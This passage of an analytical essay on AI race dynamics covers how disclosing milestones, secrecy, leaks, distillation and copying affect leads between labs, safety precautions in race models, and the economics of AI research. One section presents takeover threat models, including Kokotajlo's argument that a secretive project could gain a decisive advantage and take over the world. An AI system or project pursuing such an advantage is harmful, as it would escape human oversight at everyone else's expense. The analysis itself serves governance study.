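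Bostrom gives more weight to how openness affects competition near the goal. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so leads shrink and more developers come close to the front. The leader could then lose the chance to pause for safety work. In Bostrom's example, making an otherwise finished AI safe takes another six months, so if openness had cut the leader's lead to less than that, it would fall behind by stopping. Having more developers near the front also makes it likelier that at least one will go ahead without the safety work. The leader would also struggle to accept a safe design that performed worse, such as one that ran a hundred times more slowly.

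| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Methods spread faster | A closer race near the goal | Good in the near term, possibly dangerous later |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Safety methods and known risks | Outsiders can find mistakes and adopt solutions | The details may reveal other secrets | Good |
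| Goals and governance | Rivals have less to fear from losing | | Generally good |

Announcing a milestone is mostly openness about capabilities, which is the kind of openness Bostrom is least certain about. He expects outside scrutiny to improve safety more than performance, because developers get clear feedback when a system performs badly but can easily fool themselves about whether it is safe.

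Developers might avoid the dangers in the first row by publishing their methods now and stopping when advanced AI is near. But Bostrom points out that if a lab can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness is not a believable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considers papers and data less dangerous to share than code, and suggests that developers could publish the code that sets a system's objective but not the code that pursues it.

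Bostrom wrote when training a leading model was far cheaper. Today only a few companies have enough chips to make full use of a published method, so publication adds fewer serious competitors than he feared. It can still narrow the gap between those few, which is enough to remove the leader's chance to pause. Openness does better in Gan's model of racing labs, but only if every lab shares every finding at once, so that nobody can get ahead.

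### When knowing a rival's strength lowers the risk

Bostrom treats the effect of revealing capabilities as uncertain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, work out when it makes a race safer. They start from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the side with the higher score, capability minus safety, always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this score *performance* and add luck:

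chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance))

Here exp is the exponential function, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. When m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As m grows, luck matters less, and when m is infinite, the model becomes the same as the older one.

Decisiveness determines whether cutting corners pays. Suppose two states have the same capability and both take full precautions. Each values its own success at 1, a rival's safe success at 0.1 and a disaster at 0, so each expects 0.55. If one lowers its safety to 0.9 when m is 2, its chance of winning rises only to 55 percent and its expected payoff falls to 0.54. When m is 6, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 65 percent and its payoff to 0.62. For two states that know they are level, the equilibrium is

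safety = 2 ÷ (m × enmity)

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 0.9 in this example, the gap between the value of winning and the value of a rival's safe success. Solving the model for states that know each other's capability gives these risks.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.5 | Risk of disaster if the states are level | Risk of disaster if one is ahead by 1 in capability |
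|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 95% | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 4% |

A milestone that reveals a large gap is therefore fairly safe in this model, because the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions. The remaining risk is that a reckless follower wins by luck. A milestone that reveals a close race is very dangerous unless luck matters a lot, in which case it is harmless.

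States don't know in advance which of these a disclosure will reveal, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also average over all possible pairs of capabilities. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, making both capabilities public is safer than each state knowing only its own if m is below about 6, and riskier if m is higher. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give almost the same risk, about 49 percent, whether capabilities are public or private, so the difference appears only when the model includes luck.

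This corrects the idea that information always makes a race more dangerous. But Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the older model that a state never becomes safer by learning its own capability. A state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would help it.

In the August 2023 draft of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge helps early in a race, when research is unpredictable, and that private knowledge is safer in the final stages. In their example, the atomic bomb, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, so nobody could tell how much an extra dollar would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed considerably, and the race had become more decisive.

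It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and many new AI models are larger or better-trained versions of earlier ones. But a lab that needs a new idea to make further progress depends more on luck. Announcing a milestone could therefore be dangerous if it shows that success depends on buying more chips, but much less dangerous if it shows only that some unexplained method worked.

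Their historical cases are weaker evidence than the mathematics. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without starting a race, which fits their claim that hiding a capability can keep rivals calm. But South Africa had no close rival with a similar programme, so announcing the weapons might not have started a race either. They also count the missile gap as a case of private information, although Khrushchev constantly made false claims about his missiles, and states in their model can't lie.

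### Overestimating a rival

A lab that hides its progress may make its rivals complacent, or it may lead them to overestimate that progress. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader 0.6 ahead ran a 40 percent risk of disaster. If that leader overestimated its rival's progress and believed it was only 0.2 ahead, it would take fewer precautions and the risk would double to 80 percent, even though the rival was no stronger.

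According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a 2021 version of a paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found that overestimating a rival leads to too much investment in capability. In the 2022 version, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each side knows exactly how much the other has learned, so neither can overestimate the other. The paper still helps explain when a mistake would matter, because it shows how a follower behaves.

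In the model of Stafford and colleagues, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period they can wait, use a weaker version that they understand well, or use the strongest version they can build, which is more likely to cause a disaster. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower waits. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower uses its strongest version, and the shared risk falls if it later catches up. A state that wrongly thinks it is slightly behind a very hostile rival may therefore become reckless, while one that wrongly thinks it is hopelessly behind may give up. The United States made the more dangerous of these mistakes in the missile gap, when it believed it was behind but could catch up.

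The same paper raises a problem for Bostrom's view that sharing safety methods is good. When a technology becomes safer, states can be tempted to use stronger versions sooner. In one example with low enmity, the leader and the follower both hold back if the strongest version they can build has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time they use it. If shared research brings that chance below about 17 percent, both use it at once, and the overall risk rises. Further improvements eventually make everyone safer. A small published improvement could therefore increase the risk if labs respond by releasing much more capable models, though this does not make secrecy about safety a good idea.

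### Announcing a model without releasing it

A lab can get some of the benefits of an announcement while keeping control of the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The restriction gave those organisations time to repair their systems. It also kept competitors from training on the model's answers, so an outsider can't tell from the decision alone how much of the motive was safety.

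In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many of them came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. The Lean proofs let mathematicians confirm much of what the model had done without using it, and rivals learned that such results were possible but not how to get them. Outsiders still could not see how many problems the model had failed to solve or how much computing power it had used, both of which affect how impressive the achievement is.

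Measurements of the gap between public and restricted models are rare. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, with a 50 percent success rate. An early version of Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours at the same success rate, by METR's estimate. If that length doubles every four months, the gap represented at least 1.7 months of progress. It may have been much larger, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and other preparation before it released GPT-4. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lab that always waited six months would have internal models with about three times the effective compute of its public ones.

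The gap may grow once AI can do much of a lab's own research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected labs to keep such models internal, 4 expected a public release, and 6 gave a qualified answer, such as that it would vary by company.

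The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a lab would not want to give its competitors a tool for catching up. In 10 interviews, researchers mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a lab would do better by selling the computing only if customers paid more than ten times its cost. In six interviews, researchers raised the danger of others copying or misusing the model.

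Money was the most common reason interviewees gave for expecting a release, and it also came up in 10 interviews. A startup founder argued that labs must raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Others expected governments to step in if a lab kept such a model to itself. Some thought customers would find valuable uses that a lab full of AI specialists would miss. One researcher described a compromise in which a lab keeps its largest model and uses it to train cheaper ones for sale. That would bring in revenue without showing customers or rivals what the lab's best model can do.

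These answers are informed guesses from a small group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used an AI system to sort the answers into categories. Their own summary gives a different count, with 17 of the 25 expecting labs or governments to increasingly keep advanced models for themselves. The two counts may rest on different readings of the same interviews. Both suggest that many researchers expect more secrecy, but neither is precise enough to use as a probability.

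### How hidden progress looks from outside

Secrecy can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose the length of task that a lab's best model can complete doubles every four months. If the lab releases each model as soon as it is ready, the public sees three doublings spread over a year. If it releases only the latest model at the end of the year, the public sees an eightfold increase in a day. OpenAI's manuscripts had a similar effect on a small scale, because hundreds of results that the model had produced separately became public at the same time.

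A lab that hides a milestone conceals little about the state of AI if its rivals are close behind and release their own models. Outsiders would be badly surprised only if the lab had a long lead or if all the leading labs kept their best models internal at about the same time. The second case is plausible if the interviewed researchers are right about the value of AI that does AI research, since every lab would then have the same reason to stop selling its best model.

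Secrecy can also change how fast AI advances. If a lab hides a milestone, investors don't respond early and the overhang remains. Takeoff then starts later and may be shorter, because more chips and money are still available to add once the milestone becomes known. In the meantime, the lab's progress would be slower unless it had another source of income, as Google does.

Hiding models would also make one test for a sudden takeoff less reliable. Steadily growing AI revenue is evidence of gradual progress only if labs sell their best systems. If they keep those systems for research, revenue could grow slowly while capability grew quickly, and forecasters would notice too late.

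Labs could reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny by disclosing a milestone only to a chosen audience, an option Bostrom notes. Most of the researchers in the interview study favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far AI has automated a lab's own research. A confidential report would give a regulator time to prepare without showing rivals how close the race is, and it would make it harder for a lab to hide a model that broke an agreement to slow down. However, it would not attract investors, and anyone who read it could leak it.

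## Leaks, copying and how long a lead lasts

A lab that keeps a milestone secret can still lose its lead. Rivals may work out the method themselves once they know one exists, read about it in a paper, or hire someone who knows it. They can also train on the leader's outputs, steal its files, or download a similar model that another developer has released for free.

### How rivals catch up

Sometimes a rival needs little more than proof that something works. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's step-by-step reasoning and kept the training method secret, but it published results showing that accuracy rose when the model had more time to think. Other labs then knew where to direct their research, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. The example is disputed because American officials accuse DeepSeek of copying. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers at the journal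 *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models.

A published method saves rivals the work of discovering it. Google researchers described the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model a year later. Rivals that lack chips or skilled staff take longer. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but let people use the model only through its own service. Meta offered outside researchers the weights of a model of the same size nearly two years later. Ben Cottier studied how models like GPT-3 spread in a 2022 project for the research group Rethink Priorities. He found that developers mostly caught up through their own incremental research, and that computing power and talent were the main obstacles.

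Release dates can make a lead look longer than it was. DeepMind announced Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, in December 2021, about 18 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. But DeepMind had finished training Gopher a year earlier, so its real lag was closer to seven months.

Researchers who change employer take know-how that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Several of the people behind GPT-3, including the paper's lead author, Tom Brown, left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. Three years later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had long been the most capable model. Anthropic also needed several billion dollars to reach that point, so experience alone was not enough.

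California law generally lets employees join a competitor, so labs rely on trade-secret law instead. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied the claim. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described what the departing employees had done but no wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to file a new complaint.

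Prosecutors have had more success against individuals. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. Documents like these save a rival some engineering, but the rival still has to build the machines and train a model. Leaked weights save much more, because the model is already trained. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Anyone with a suitable computer could then run LLaMA and build on it, though it was not the best model at the time.

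Developers can also give the weights away, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai did with V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on hacking and other computer security tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A lab further behind than that could partly catch up by downloading one of them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that such models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily get around their safeguards.

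American labs also benefit from open models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot AI model to generate early training data for its own model.

### How much distillation helps

Distillation lets a rival copy part of what a model does without seeing its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar complaint to a congressional committee earlier that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The article also notes that American labs face accusations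 of training on other people's work without permission.

In September three American security agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and claims it has made their development times "significantly shorter", but does not say by how much. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

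The accusers also have interests at stake. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reports that Anthropic, which already supported limits on chip exports, used the campaigns to argue for them, saying that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips. China has rejected the accusations.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model contains some of the best evidence of what distillation can achieve. It compares two ways of improving a smaller model from Alibaba. The smaller model solved 47 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, and 73 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusation are 20 times as many, so campaigns of that size could have made a real difference. Outsiders don't know how many of the exchanges the three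 companies used for training.

Distillation works less well for skills that the training examples don't cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well but barely improved on tasks those answers didn't cover.

A rival can distil only the models that the leader lets people use. By the time the rival has collected a model's answers and trained on them, the leader may have a better model. Distillation can therefore shorten a rival's lag, but the rival needs its own research to get ahead.

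### Measured lags

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI found that the 17 leaders from then to June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led for a median of about seven weeks.

The seven-week figure understates how long rivals needed to catch up, because a lab's own next model often overtakes its leading one. GPT-5 led for 61 days in 2025 before OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro overtook it. No rival's model scored higher than GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so OpenAI's lead lasted 103 days. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together led for 194 days.

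Some differences between the top models' scores are also too small to mean much. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but each score could be wrong by several points.

Other measurements compare groups of developers.

| Follower and leader | Average or range of lag | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general capability | 3 months | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI |
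| Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months | Most of 2025 | AISI |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | Recent models in 2026 | AISI |
| Chinese and American models, general capability | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's main score to be higher raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals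 about seven months of progress.

Open models fell slightly further behind in general capability but moved closer on cyber tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data, had earlier put the general gap at four to eight months and found that it was narrowing. Together, these results show no clear trend. The true gap may also be larger than any of these estimates, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading labs don't always release their best models.

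Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries should not give up safety rules to gain speed, because the leads they hope for disappear within months. His main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. This shows convergence, but a small difference in scores can still take months to close. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models were never less than four months behind. Abiri's conclusion also depends on how much a lead of a few months matters, which varies with how fast AI is improving.

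### Whether faster progress widens the gap

If two labs follow the same path and one is ahead, the gap between them is

gap in effective compute = yearly growth factor^(lead in years)

Four months is a third of a year, so if effective compute triples each year, a leader four months ahead has 3^(1/3), or about 1.4, times the follower's effective compute. The table shows how faster growth changes this gap if the lead stays fixed in months, and how it changes the lead if the gap stays fixed.

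| Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap if the lead stays at four months | Lead if the gap stays at 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.9 months |
| 100-fold | 4.6-fold | 1 month |

The lead stays at four months if each lab speeds up only when its own AI becomes good enough to do research. Suppose the leader reaches that point and its growth jumps from 3-fold to 100-fold a year, while the follower gets there four months later. During those four months, the leader's effective compute grows 4.6-fold and the follower's grows 1.4-fold, so the gap in effective compute widens from 1.4-fold to 4.6-fold.

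If both labs speed up on the same day, perhaps because they buy the same AI research tools, the gap stays at 1.4-fold, but the follower then needs only a month to reach the leader's current level. Anyone who expects faster progress to strengthen the leader is therefore assuming that the leader can keep the cause of the speedup to itself for a while.

If rivals can always copy a method within six months, a leader can never use it to get more than six months ahead. But a six-month lead is a larger gap when progress is faster. It is a 1.7-fold gap if growth is 3-fold a year, and a 10-fold gap if growth is 100-fold a year.

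In a series of blog posts in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI progress would spread across many projects or stay within one. Hanson thought intelligence depends on many small improvements made in many places, and that projects that traded tools and ideas would outgrow any project that worked alone. He noted that the gains from farming and industry had spread far beyond the places where they began. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to redesign itself could improve very quickly inside one project, because each improvement would help it find the next. He also expected AI designs to differ too much for developers to trade parts easily.

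Events since then have mostly fitted Hanson's view. Labs build on the same published designs, their researchers change employers, and leads last for months. Distillation also weakens Yudkowsky's point about trade, because it works between models with different designs. Any of them can learn from text that another has written.

But Yudkowsky was describing AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and today's systems still depend heavily on human researchers. Many of the AI researchers in the interviews described earlier expected labs to keep a model in-house if it could speed up AI research. If they are right, labs will share less just as their own AI starts to drive progress, and the past few years will be a poor guide to what comes next.

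### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom compared the size of a lead with the length of takeoff. He thought that if takeoff took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second one started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it together, and if it took months, either could happen. Katja Grace added that until AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader during that stage.

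Davidson estimates that effective compute must grow 10,000-fold during takeoff. If that growth is steady, a four-month lead would mean a gap in effective compute of roughly 2.8-fold in a three-year takeoff, 22-fold in a one-year takeoff, and the full 10,000-fold in a four-month takeoff. For comparison, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was 300-fold. A lead like those of recent years would therefore look modest in a three-year takeoff but overwhelming in one that lasts a few months.

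Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He thought that the Germany of 1939, moved back to 1910, could have defeated the whole world, so a technological lead of 30 years could be enough. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between 3 years and 3.6 months would be equivalent. The lower figure is about as long as OpenAI's lead with GPT-5.

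Kokotajlo also explained how a project could build up such a lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In his simple model, every project can use all published innovations and its own secret ones. Suppose the world has published 1,000 innovations, the leader has 50 secret ones and its closest rival has 40. The leader can use 1,050 and the rival 1,040. New published innovations add equally to both totals, so the lead grows if the leader keeps adding secrets faster than the rival does.

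He expected spying to speed up much less than research, because spying would still rely on people and institutions. He also thought that rich backers could fund a secretive project for years, as Google had done with DeepMind. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a project would be able to take over the world in such a takeoff.

Paul Christiano objected that companies sell their technology to pay for more research, so a project that hoarded its innovations would have less money than its competitors and fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors could cover the difference for a few years. But if AI were making the whole economy grow very fast, investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be too poor, compared with everyone else, to fund it a few years later.

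Another reply was that a lab could sell access to its AI while keeping the methods secret, as Google does with its search engine. Most frontier labs now do this, which brings in income without forcing them to publish. Rivals can still use distillation to learn something from the outputs customers see.

One objection to the historical comparison was that Germany in 1939 needed more fuel and steel than the world of 1910 could have supplied. One reply also cited the American failure in Afghanistan. The 30-year figure comes from large countries, whereas a project that spends $1 billion a year has about one 100,000th of the world's income. It would have to double in size about 17 times to match the world economy. A company with OpenAI's current revenue would have to double about 11 times.

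Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument. He still thought that a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, but he concluded that such an advantage becomes much less likely as progress is spread more widely among projects. One possible reason is that a four-month lead shrinks to one month when everyone speeds up together, as the right-hand column of the last table shows. A project therefore can't assume that its lead, measured in months, will stay the same when progress is much faster.

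*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats keeping a lead in AI and turning it into a decisive advantage over other countries as separate problems. A company might solve neither. Christiano thought that a firm whose AI made it economically dominant was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's. He worried more about governments, and agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that getting that far ahead would take less time as progress sped up. A government that controlled its country's leading lab would already have an army, and could pay for secret research by taxing the companies that sold AI openly.

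## Who captures the returns and how that changes investment

A lead of a few months is worth paying for only if the leader can earn enough from it before rivals catch up. Competition distorts that reward in two opposite ways.

Suppose a research project would cost a lab $10 billion and be worth $30 billion to the world, but rivals would copy the results so quickly that the lab would keep only $8 billion of that value. The lab turns the project down, although the world would be $20 billion better off with it. The $22 billion that would go to others is a *spillover*, and spillovers make firms invest too little.

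Now suppose a different $10 billion project would improve the lab's model only slightly. The improvement is worth $2 billion, but it would also win the lab $11 billion of profit that a rival now earns. The lab expects to gain $13 billion and goes ahead, so the world spends $10 billion to gain $2 billion. Economists call this *business stealing*, and it makes firms invest too much. Announcing a milestone can add to both effects, because rivals learn from it without paying and see how much business they could lose.

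### How much innovators keep

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got nearly all the rest. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), added estimates for major industries.

His method starts from productivity. If a company finds a cheaper way to make its product and leaves the price alone, it keeps the whole saving. If the price falls as much as the cost, customers get everything. Nordhaus measured how profits moved with productivity across the economy, and concluded that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the gain, a share that shrank by about 20 percent a year as competitors copied them. With future gains discounted at 10 percent a year, those numbers give

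share kept = 7% × 10 ÷ (10 + 20) = 2.3%

which is close to his published figure.

The estimate may be too low, because productivity also grows from things no innovator could charge for, such as public research and better schools. If innovators caused only half of the growth, they kept about 4.4 percent of the value they created. The estimate is also an average, and some companies, such as drug makers with strong patents, keep far more.

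*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) found in data on individual American firms that an extra dollar of research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that spent it. Research by one firm can help another by teaching it something and hurt it by taking its customers. To separate these effects, the study measured how closely firms matched in the fields where they patent and the industries where they sell. To check that the research caused the effects, it used changes in tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects.

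Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the work with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. Their calculation is short:

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

The 2.345 is a typical firm's yearly sales divided by its accumulated research. When that research grows by 1 percent, the firm's output grows by 0.015 percent. When research by firms with similar technology grows by 1 percent, the firm's output grows by 0.231 percent. The 0.086 is how much rivals' research reduces a firm's market value, and the 0.5 reflects an assumption that half of this loss comes from lost sales and the rest from lower prices.

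About 10 of the 13.6 points come at rivals' expense. Business stealing is therefore most of a firm's incentive to do research, but firms still do too little research because the spillovers are much larger. That conclusion doesn't depend on the assumed 0.5. If all the damage came from lost sales, the private return would be 24 percent, still less than half the social return. In the original study's data, the private return was 20.7 percent and the social return was 55.0 percent.

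The formulas treat all firms as equal in size and equally connected, and the sample contains only listed companies that patent, whereas frontier labs depend more on secrecy than on patents. Investors may also misjudge spillovers during a boom. Lucking and colleagues found that in the decade around the dot-com bubble, a firm's market value rose 48 percent more than usual in response to research by technological neighbours, and fell 38 percent less in response to research by rivals. They attribute this to market exuberance, which could also explain part of the rise in rivals' shares after ChatGPT.

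### What firms spend to win a prize

Business stealing is easiest to see in a contest for a prize of fixed size. In the standard model,

chance of winning = a firm's spending ÷ everyone's spending

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 and each spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning, so it expects 50 − 25 = 25. If one raises its spending to 30, its chance of winning rises to 54.5 percent, but its expected profit falls to 24.5. If it cuts its spending to 20, its profit falls to 24.4. Spending 25 each is therefore a Nash equilibrium. With n equal firms, the total is

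total spending = prize × (n − 1) ÷ n

so two firms spend half of the prize and five spend 80 percent of it. The table also shows what happens if the firms agree to split half of the prize equally, whoever wins.

| Number of firms | Total spending | Expected profit per firm | Total spending with half shared | Expected profit per firm with half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 37.5 |
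| 3 | 67 | 11.1 | 33 | 22.2 |
| 5 | 80 | 4 | 40 | 12 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 45 | 5.5 |

If the shared half went to the public instead, the firms would spend just as little, since only the other half would depend on winning. But each of five firms would expect a profit of 2, down from 4 with no sharing.

A milestone can raise total spending by a larger percentage than it raises the prize, because it also attracts new firms. Suppose entering the contest costs 3. With a prize of 100, five firms enter and spend 80 in total. If a milestone doubles everyone's estimate of the prize, eight firms enter and spend 175. Agreeing to share the prize can also attract entrants. If all entrants split half of the original prize equally and competed for the other half, 17 firms would enter, so a sharing agreement would need a fixed list of members.

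Whether the spending is wasteful depends on what share of the technology's value the winner captures. Suppose the prize of 100 is 2 percent of that value, as Nordhaus's estimate suggests. The technology is then worth 5,000, and if people discount the future at 5 percent, a year's delay loses 250 of that value. Five firms spend 30 more than two firms would, so the extra spending is worthwhile if it brings the technology forward by about six weeks. If the winner would capture half of the value, the technology is worth only 200, and the extra spending would have to save three years. This calculation leaves out any danger from haste, which could outweigh the benefit of getting the technology sooner.

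### How quickly an AI capability becomes cheap

AI labs lose their returns mostly through falling prices. They usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and correctly answered 33 percent of a set of hard science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model answered 53 percent for $0.12 per million tokens.

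Epoch AI measured such declines on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell 40-fold a year, and declines at other performance levels ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The steepest declines were recent, so they may not last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found declines of only 5-fold to 10-fold a year and gives three reasons for the difference.

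Their main reason is that they measured the cost of completing a whole test, while Epoch AI measured the price per token. A reasoning model writes out many steps before it answers, so if its tokens cost half as much but it uses ten times as many, the job costs five times as much. They also started in April 2024, a year after the date that Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives for its finding, so they missed early declines that may have been unusually steep. Finally, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. For a lab's customers, the cost of the whole job matters more than the price of a token.

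Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold fall in price per year to better algorithms, and the rest of the fall to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. The price of reaching the highest scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. A new capability therefore seems to lose its scarcity value fastest soon after it appears.

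At the same time, the cost of running the best available models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) likewise found that prices of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices followed no steady downward trend. A lab can therefore keep charging high prices as long as it keeps replacing its best model. It is unclear whether customers now pay less for a finished task. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to measure this from April 2025 but could not establish whether the price had risen or fallen, mainly because it had token counts only from summer 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months.

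### A model's profitable life

A 10-fold decline a year means the price of a given capability halves every 3.6 months. Suppose a model brings in $1 billion a month when it is released, and the lab has to cut its price at that rate to keep usage steady. The model will bring in about $5.2 billion over its life. If half of that pays for the chips that serve customers, $2.6 billion is left to cover training and research. With a 5-fold decline a year, $3.7 billion would be left. If the price fell 10-fold a year but customers used five times as much each year, revenue would only halve annually, and $8.7 billion would be left.

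AI companies sell some models for only a few months. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025 and withdrew it that July. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its main model was less than the company had spent on research in the four months before releasing the model. Some of that research also helped later models, so the profit from GPT-5 didn't have to cover all of it.

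The few profit margins that have become public mostly exclude the cost of training. According to The Information, OpenAI kept about 70 percent of its revenue from paying users in October 2025 after covering the cost of serving them, up from 52 percent at the end of 2024. Anthropic's gross margin for 2025 was reportedly about 40 percent. DeepSeek published a theoretical margin of about 85 percent for one day in early 2025, but said its real revenue was much lower because it gave away much of its service and offered discounts. Judging by these figures, selling access to a finished model can be profitable, even if the sales don't repay the cost of developing it.

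Chip suppliers also take a share. Nvidia's gross profit has been more than 70 percent of its sales in recent years, so much of the money that a milestone brings to a lab becomes profit for Nvidia.

### Whether investors expect one winner

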